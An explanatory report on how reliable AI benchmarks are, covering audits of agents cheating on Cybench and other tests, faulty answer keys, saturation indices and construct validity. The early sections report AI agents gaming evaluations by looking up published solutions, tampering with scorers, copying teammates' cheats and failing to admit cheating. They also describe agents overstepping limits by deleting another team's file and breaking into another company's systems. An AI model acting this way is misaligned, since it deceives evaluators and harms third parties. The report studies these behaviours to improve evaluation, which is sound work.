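The plain rule hardly changed the pass rate, but it raised the legitimate solve rate by almost 10 points. Models had therefore been looking up solutions to some puzzles that they could solve themselves. At baseline, no model legitimately solved either "diffecient" or "frog-waf". Under the strictest instructions, four models solved "diffecient" and five solved "frog-waf". On two other puzzles, "failproof" and "robust-cbc", all 18 passes under the three sets of instructions involved cheating, so there is no sign that any model could solve them unaided.

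Some models appeared to cheat more after a warning. Gemini 3 Flash cheated on 7 puzzles at baseline, 16 under the plain rule and none under the detailed rule. Qwen3 Coder Next went from no cheated passes at baseline to two under the detailed rule. In Dreadnode's shorter account of the study, Kouremetis (2026) reports such "backfire effects" in four models, but the full paper attributes the increases to noise. Even without any cheating, a puzzle's result changed between conditions 18.9% of the time, so a model's total can easily move by four puzzles out of 23. The increase for Gemini 3 Flash was larger, but it coincided with unusually long sessions and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

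There is better evidence that instructions work less well against some kinds of cheating than others. Attempts with a forbidden web search fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the strictest instructions, while attempts in which a model searched the test system itself for the answer went from 15 to 20. In seven attempts under the strictest instructions, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. In one of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it, but did so about 80 messages later, when it was still stuck.

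### Why earlier audits found so little

Earlier audits of Cybench found little cheating. NIST reported it in about 0.3% of logs in late 2025, and in April 2026 the Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful records (3.4%). Both figures are far below Dreadnode's 37.1%. Chance can't explain the difference, because Dreadnode's figure is based on 210 passes and has a margin of error of roughly ±7 points, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated models and puzzles.

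Dreadnode's 37.1% is higher than NIST's figure partly because the two used different denominators. Dreadnode's is a share of successful records, while NIST's is the share of all logs in which an agent had solved a task with an online solution. The nearest equivalent in Dreadnode's data is 78 cheated passes out of 506 attempts, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. Meerkat also used successful records as its denominator, so the gap between its figure and Dreadnode's must have other causes.

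The instructions given to the models probably explain part of the difference between Dreadnode's and Meerkat's cheating rates. Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode point out that other evaluations may already forbid cheating by default. Under their own strictest instructions, 11 of 185 passes (5.9%) involved cheating, which is not significantly different from Meerkat's 3.4%. Dreadnode also defined cheating more broadly. Meerkat counted only confirmed use of a published solution or tampering with the tests, while Dreadnode counted searching for a solution even if the model wasn't confirmed to have used one.

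The choice of tasks also affects how often models cheat, because they cheat most when they are stuck. At baseline, 86% of the models cheated on "failproof", but none did on the easier "flecksofgold" puzzle. Dreadnode used only medium-difficulty puzzles, while NIST used all 40 Cybench tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, described models exploiting faults in METR's scoring code. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's rates as 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and more than 30% on research engineering.

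NIST also tested older models and found three cases of cheating for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any cheating rate, whether for Cybench or for AI agents in general, depends on the models, the instructions and what the auditor counts as cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a useful check on Dreadnode's results because its cybersecurity tasks have explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that all five models tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Dreadnode also tested three of the five models. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, AISI's rate lies between Dreadnode's rates under its plain rule and its detailed one. For GPT-5.5, AISI's 11.4% is higher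 than both of Dreadnode's rates (8.7% and 4.3%). The tasks differed, but the rough agreement suggests that Dreadnode's results with rules in place are not unusually high.

### The newest models

Most of the models in these audits are no longer the latest. In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models, several of them released in November. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

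| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The intervals are wide because there were so few scenarios (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order among the leaders is uncertain. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, is far too large to be noise. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, as the two Claude Opus versions show. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

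Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the scenarios secret, which makes them harder to train for. The scenarios differ from benchmark items, so nobody can use a rate of 0.8% to correct a model's score on Cybench or SWE-bench.

A low average rate of cheating can also hide high rates in particular settings. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the record of submissions was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".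 Models could therefore cheat far more in a harness that lets agents read one another's work than when they work alone.

### What audits cost and what they miss

Finding cheats takes far more work than calculating a score. Dreadnode's records contain about 168,000 messages, and at ten seconds each a person would need about 470 hours to read them. NIST warns that full manual review can be too slow and that spot checks can miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of records contain a cheat, someone who reads 100 at random has only a 26% chance of finding one:

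1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 0.26.

A 95% chance requires reading about 1,000 records. AISI reviews the records behind its published capability results by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheat has inflated them. It adds that this review delays results and can't always salvage them, since cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Language models can read records much faster than people, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems. But Dreadnode's judging model tended to overlook cheats in records of more than 100 messages, and the average record had 111. The team therefore added the program that searches for known patterns, though it can't recognise a method that nobody has thought of. The team didn't measure the judge's accuracy separately before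 the study. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models under test and had the second-lowest rate of cheating. The later checks make favouritism an unlikely explanation, but a judge from outside the group would have removed the doubt.

Asking the model what it did is not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. Even a complete record of the model's actions can't show that it remembered a solution from training, because recalling it requires no suspicious action.

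Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building tasks in which cheating is easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. ImpossibleBench uses programming tasks that no model can pass without breaking the specification, so every pass involves cheating. Both methods show how readily a model takes shortcuts, but they don't identify which passes on an ordinary benchmark were legitimate.

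It often takes less work to block ways of cheating before a test than to deal with cheating afterwards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that 13 models with tools but no internet access cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Making the test environment more secure cut cheating by 88%.

### How to score a cheated pass

An evaluator who finds a cheated pass in an audit must still decide how to score it, and the choice can change the result substantially. In the Dreadnode study, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 of the 23 puzzles at baseline and passed 11 of those, and it passed all eight of the others. Its score is therefore 19 of 23 if cheated passes count, but 8 of 23 if they are treated as failures.

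| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count cheated passes as passes | 19 / 23 | 83% |
| Count them as failures | 8 / 23 | 35% |
| Leave out every attempt with cheating | 8 / 8 | 100% |
| Repeat the test with the plain rule, counting only legitimate passes | 20 / 23 | 87% |
| Repeat it with the detailed rule, counting only legitimate passes | 14 / 23 | 61% |

Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives the most misleading figure, because the model tended to cheat on the hard puzzles and only the easier ones remain. Counting cheated passes as failures is reasonable for a buyer if the shortcut would make the work worthless, as faking a test result would, but it gives a poor estimate of ability. The model solved 14 or 20 puzzles legitimately when told to, so a safety assessment based on the 35% figure would have badly understated its ability.

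A repeat test is the best way to measure ability, provided the evaluator repeats every item for every model. Repeating only the cheated items gives models that cheat an extra try. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each puzzle, and cheats only after an honest attempt has failed. If it gets a second, honest attempt at each of those puzzles, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, while an equally able model that never cheats will score 50%.

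Evaluators should therefore state the rules, block the ways of cheating they know about and run the whole test again. If a model still cheats, counting those passes as failures keeps the number of items the same for every model. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend publishing the pass rate and the legitimate solve rate side by side, so readers can see how much counting cheated passes changes the score. They found no such audit of cybersecurity results in the reports of the four developers that evaluate these abilities. Anthropic did exclude cheated attempts from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores, but didn't apply the same check to its cybersecurity results.

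## Faulty questions and saturated benchmarks

In the six months to February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, after much faster earlier gains. A slowdown like this could mean that the models are near the limit of their ability or that nobody could fairly pass the remaining items. The scores look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the items to tell which is true.

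### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any task with a reported flaw. The reviewers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable model or programmer.

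In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation that wasn't specified in the issue. In one issue, the task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human repair added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A repair that reads type hints correctly but gives its function another name fails before the tests check what it does.

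In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for more than the issue asked. One SymPy issue concerns the function `nthroot_mod`, which sometimes missed zero as a solution to an equation. The human programmer fixed that fault and two others in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault in the issue but failed the tests for the other two, which the issue didn't mention. The last seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

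Three experts had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, before OpenAI accepted it into the benchmark. The later reviewers knew better where to look, because a strong model had repeatedly failed the tasks.

### A ceiling near 84%

It is easy to misread the 59.4% as the share of SWE-bench Verified that is broken. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so they aren't typical of the other 362. As a share of the whole benchmark, the flawed tasks come to

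82 / 500 = 16.4%,

and a model that resolved every other task but none of these would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The 80.9% record is about 404 tasks. If the record-holder passed no flawed tasks, it resolved 97% of the 418 others. But GPT-5.2 unexpectedly passed 31 flawed tasks. If the record-holder did as well on those, it resolved only about 373 of the others, or 89%. In either case, flawed tasks account for more than half of its roughly 95 failures. The slowdown was therefore mostly due to the test, though the models still had some real failures to fix.

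GPT-5.2's successes also show that a model can score above 83.6%. Reports in spring 2026 put one model at 93.9%, or about 469 tasks. If that score is right, the model passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered the human repairs from training, or copied them during the test. It may also have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or fixed neighbouring faults without being asked. Some of the 82 may just have been hard, because the reviewers' category included "extremely difficult" tasks as well as impossible ones.

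Memorisation has the most direct evidence, since leading models could recite some of the repairs, but it may not explain all 51 passes. Whatever the explanation, every point above 83.6% must come from tasks on which a correct repair of the stated issue isn't enough to pass, so a rise from 84% to 94% is weak evidence of greater skill at repairing software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

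### SWE-bench Pro and tests that are too easy to pass

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark, made about five months earlier.

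An automated filter first examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own codebase, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

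If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%, yet the best one had 80.3%. Part of the explanation is that some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. If a test barely checks the requested feature, an incomplete repair can pass. The agents' review put 4.1% of all tasks in this category and the engineers put 9.4% there. Taking those tasks out of the totals gives a better estimate of the ceiling:

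| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, tests too easy to pass | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks that may block a correct repair | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The best score is still above both ceilings, so the leading model must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that should have been unfair to it. It may have passed some of them by copying from the projects' stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that such copying had already led the ranking company Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro.

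OpenAI's filter probably missed many lenient tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too easy to pass produces few failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, examined 100 random tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a program that still required one would pass. The post quotes an analysis by Claude for this task, so its findings rest partly on a model's judgement.

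*SWE-ABS* (2026) generated stronger tests for SWE-bench and found that one in five repairs previously counted as solutions was wrong. Of the wrong repairs, 46% contained faulty logic that happened to work on the original tests, and 29% fixed the main case but missed related code. If the same proportion held for a model with 400 passes out of 500, only 320 of its repairs would be correct, and its score would fall from 80% to 64%. Some of the stronger tests could be too narrow and reject correct repairs, which would make the one-in-five estimate too high.

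Narrow tests lower the average score and lenient tests raise it, so a total can end up roughly right by accident. These errors don't cancel in the same way when models are compared, because a lenient test gives a shallow repair the same credit as a complete one.

### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks with short answers have the same trouble in their answer keys. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours or days. Epoch AI runs it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. The first version of its hardest group, Tier 4, had 48 private problems, each worth 2.1 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that two of them were found to be faulty in January 2026. On one, the grading program had been rejecting correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models.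 A public problem was also worded incorrectly, and several models had answered it correctly as written, but their answers didn't match the key.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The human review that followed found more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

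Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Correcting them raised every model's score but left the ranking similar. Claude Fable 5 came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the harder tier. Tier 4 has 41 private problems left, which gives its score a margin of about ±10 points, so these results no longer show that it is harder for this model than Tiers 1–3.

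Errors are a bigger problem in some physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 answers that graders had rejected on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. It attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47% to 79%. The study also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, and the same model's average there rose from 61% to 87% after correction.

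Experts can make such mistakes even on problems taken from their own research. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong. When the team consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

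### Why the best models' failures are so often the test's fault

These audits don't necessarily mean that new benchmarks contain more errors than old ones. Suppose a fraction e of the items have a wrong key, and a model answers a fraction a of all items correctly. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, then

share of rejected answers that are the key's fault = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

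If 5% of the items have wrong keys, those items account for 10% of the errors recorded for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, 34% at an accuracy of 90%, and 72% at 98%. The share rises because better models make fewer mistakes of their own. A small error rate in the key that hardly mattered when models scored 50% can therefore determine the ranking of the top models when they score above 90%.

This is also why the percentages from different audits can't be compared directly. Each depends on how the auditors picked the items:

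| Benchmark | Items behind the percentage | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 that the graders marked wrong | 88% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 60% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731, though reviewers read only 286 | 27–34% |

Checking only the questions a model failed saves time, but it biases the correction in the model's favour. Auditors will restore points that the model lost because the answer key was wrong, but they will never notice wrong answers that matched an error in the key. Deleting a question because a model failed it raises that model's score, even if the question was sound. Repairing the question is safer, because the model can still fail the repaired version. An audit should also include a random sample of the answers that the scorer accepted.

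### An index of saturation

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still stop being useful for comparing the best models if they all do equally well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models can't be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition is met, they call it stagnation. The top five models on LiveBench, for example, scored within 1.1 points of one another at around 79%, well below the maximum. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, and the paper cites the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

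To measure how tightly the top models are packed, the researchers compare the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%:

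SE = √( [0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018] / 22.4 ) = 0.0338

R = 0.0100 / 0.0338 = 0.296

index = e^(−0.296²) = 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark's saturation "high" if it scores 0.7 or above on their scale and "very high" at 0.9 or above. Humanity's Last Exam, where 11.4 points separate the first- and fifth-ranked models, has a saturation score of 0.22.

The formula divides by √n, where the usual standard error divides by n, so it treats 500 items as if there were only 22. The researchers did this because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise look unsaturated whatever the scores were. With the usual formula, though, the index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as "low" saturation. In the researchers' own check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, when the formula used n.

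The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore good evidence that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but weaker evidence that any given benchmark is no longer useful. On a 500-item test at the 0.7 threshold, the gap between first and fifth place is 2.8 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

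The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. It takes the highest observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although the top models still failed about a fifth of LiveBench.

### What 60 benchmarks can show

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the reports AI companies publish with new models. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. The team also recorded each benchmark's age, size, languages, answer format and other properties to see which were associated with saturation.

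Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old. The difference was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as only suggestive. In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. More items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

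Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. This fits the common-sense view that experts can write harder questions, but the groups still differed in age, and the comparison can't separate the effect of expert authorship from that of difficulty. Multilingual benchmarks were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones, which may explain why they also looked more durable.

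The finding that has attracted the most attention, that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, rests on only 4 private benchmarks out of 60. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. The data are therefore compatible with secrecy greatly reducing saturation, having no effect, or increasing it. Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on hidden items alone, and a better argument for that advice is that hiding items can prevent memorisation but can't stop models from getting better at the task.

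The study also can't establish why older benchmarks saturate. The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, which may well happen. But models have also improved enormously, and the older tests were written for weaker ones, so age would predict saturation even if no developer optimised for a benchmark. The sample may also hide part of the trend. Companies stop reporting tests on which every model scores 99%, and the team left out benchmarks without up-to-date results, so the old benchmarks that remain may be unusually slow to saturate. A study of 60 popular benchmarks at one moment can show that saturation is common among them, but finding its causes would take repeated measurements over time, or an experiment in which otherwise similar tests receive different amounts of exposure.

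### When saturation means success

Saturation can be a sign of success. Akhtar and colleagues say that a task can be considered solved once models saturate a valid test of it. *TheoPhysEval* is a plausible example, because nobody had published the answers, the experts had corrected their mistakes, and a model solved 49 of 50 problems. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy on similar problems runs from about 90% to almost 100%. The physicists conclude that the best agents can now do this kind of well-defined calculation accurately, but that a person still needs to choose which calculations are worth doing.

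The benchmark can no longer rank the two leaders with any confidence. Astra solved all 46 problems that Claude Opus 5.5 solved and three more, but a 3–0 split would happen by chance a quarter of the time even if the two were equally capable. The benchmark still separates both from weaker models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34 problems, and two open-weight models, which solved 27 and 21. It may suit a buyer choosing between cheap models, even if it is saturated for a laboratory comparing its newest ones.

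When models are equally accurate, other differences matter more. Astra's run cost $116 and Opus's cost $240, so a physics department could reasonably choose on price. A saturated test is also useful as a minimum requirement. If a new version of a model scores 85% where its predecessor scored 98%, something has gone wrong.

This optimistic reading depends on the test being valid, and many tests aren't. Akhtar and colleagues found that 40 of their 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as contamination or wrong labels. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a faulty benchmark the worst case, because it makes people falsely confident that a question about an ability has been settled.

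### Longer tasks and fewer people who can check them

Saturated benchmarks can be replaced with harder items, but each new set costs more to make and check. METR's work shows how quickly this becomes a problem. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

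Estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, requires some tasks that it usually passes and some that it usually fails. When a model passes nearly everything, its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

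Adding longer tasks narrows the interval, but someone has to find out how long they take humans. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 27 hours would require 2,430 hours of skilled work, more than one person works in a year. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, it will be ten times as long a year from now, and a single human attempt at a task of that length will take almost seven working weeks.

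Many important tasks have no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR added in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither test is saturated, but both depend on expert opinion. Experts disagree, get tired and can read only so many submissions, so scoring error grows as the tasks become more interesting.

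One way around this is to use unsolved mathematical problems, because a computer can check a proof that no person has found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures from a well-known list of open problems. A model passes by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The benchmark therefore needs no answer key, which could contain errors, but a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could still make a question faulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

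A test this hard can fail to distinguish between models, because those that can't prove any of the 68 conjectures all score zero, however much they differ in ability. If the fifth model solved nothing, Akhtar and colleagues' index would be 0.78, or "high" saturation, even though the benchmark is almost entirely unsolved. Once someone solves a problem, it can't serve as an open problem again, because the next model may have had access to the proof.

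## Whether benchmarks measure what their names say

A benchmark can measure something other than the ability in its name, even if its answer key is correct and its scores still separate the best models. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for is called construct validity. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have the same difficulty measuring traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality.

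### A reasoning test that also tests formatting

*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 0 out of 200 on a reasoning test. For 167 of the tasks, the scoring program looked for a line beginning "ANSWER:". Spot checks showed the model working step by step to the correct answer but not reliably finishing with that line, so the zero measured formatting. If further training had raised the score to 120, the gain could have come from better reasoning or just from learning to write the line.

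Larger models have the same problem. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, when asked for a direct answer, usually gave it without the box that the prompt required, so a strict scorer couldn't read it.

Even a small difference in formatting can change a ranking. Suppose model A reasons correctly on 80% of items and writes the required line 90% of the time, while model B manages 75% and 99%. If the two skills are independent, the scores are

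A: 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

B: 0.75 × 0.99 = 74%,

so the worse reasoner wins. A scorer that accepts the answer in any form would put A ahead.

A more tolerant scorer doesn't help if the format itself makes the model reason worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output lowered reasoning scores in every open-weight model tested, though recent closed models resisted the effect. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell to 10% when it had to put its answer straight into a software command, with no room to reason first. Letting two models reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy they had lost to formatting.

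A firm that feeds a model's answers into other software needs the model to format them correctly. But a score that combines formatting and reasoning is misleading when it is published as "reasoning".

An unintended skill can also raise a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a program that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays by recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images that showed drains.

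### Agreement between tests

Researchers can look for such problems by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between tests of different abilities. Researchers usually measure agreement by the correlation between two tests' rankings, which is about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

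If two reasoning tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but only 0.4 with two knowledge tests, that supports the labels. If all four tests had correlations of 0.8 with one another, the correlations would give no evidence that "reasoning" and "knowledge" were different abilities. If the two reasoning tests had a correlation of only 0.2, either at least one would have the wrong name or "reasoning" would cover several abilities.

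Two tests can also agree because they share a format, rather than because they measure the same ability. If two reasoning tests both require an "ANSWER:" line, models that omit it will do badly on both. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every trait by every method to show whether results depended more on the trait or on the method. AI benchmarks seldom cover every such combination.

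### What benchmark papers leave out

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark creators justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts answered a fixed list of questions, including what the creators claimed to measure, where they got the items and how they scored the answers.

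About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their benchmark with similar ones. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Many teams also used convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they were easy to get. The review puts the share at 27% in its recommendations, but its results section says that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling entirely and another 27.0% partly, which would make 39%. Convenient items can be unusual in ways that affect scores. For instance, the mathematics contest AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't show that a model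 can handle harder arithmetic.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some cited in launch announcements. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper doesn't defend it.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define the ability they want to measure, isolate it from other skills, sample items representatively, explain any reuse of old data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, study the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because GSM8K's creators said the problems required both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes.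 They would also let models answer with an expression for a computer to evaluate, so that arithmetic slips don't count as bad reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about results that people present as "logical reasoning".

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks. The researchers found them by starting with a well-known 2021 critique and following its references and later citations. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including weak construct validity. Because they selected papers for being critical, the review can't show how common any fault is, and is more useful for explaining how the faults arise. One study it cites examined four fairness benchmarks and found that they left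 terms such as "stereotype" undefined. Another objected to using the bar exam to measure legal skill, since answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job.

### 53 models on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested whether benchmarks match their labels. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They then dropped four that hardly separated the models and four whose results seemed to depend on output formatting, which left 48.

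Capability tests with different labels correlated about as strongly as those with the same label, except for summarisation. To check this with individual answers, the team hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning tests therefore differed from one another at least as much as from the knowledge tests.

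The range of models may explain part of this. The open ones had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, and a very weak model will do badly on both reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability, so differences that matter to someone choosing between two leading models might not show up in their data.

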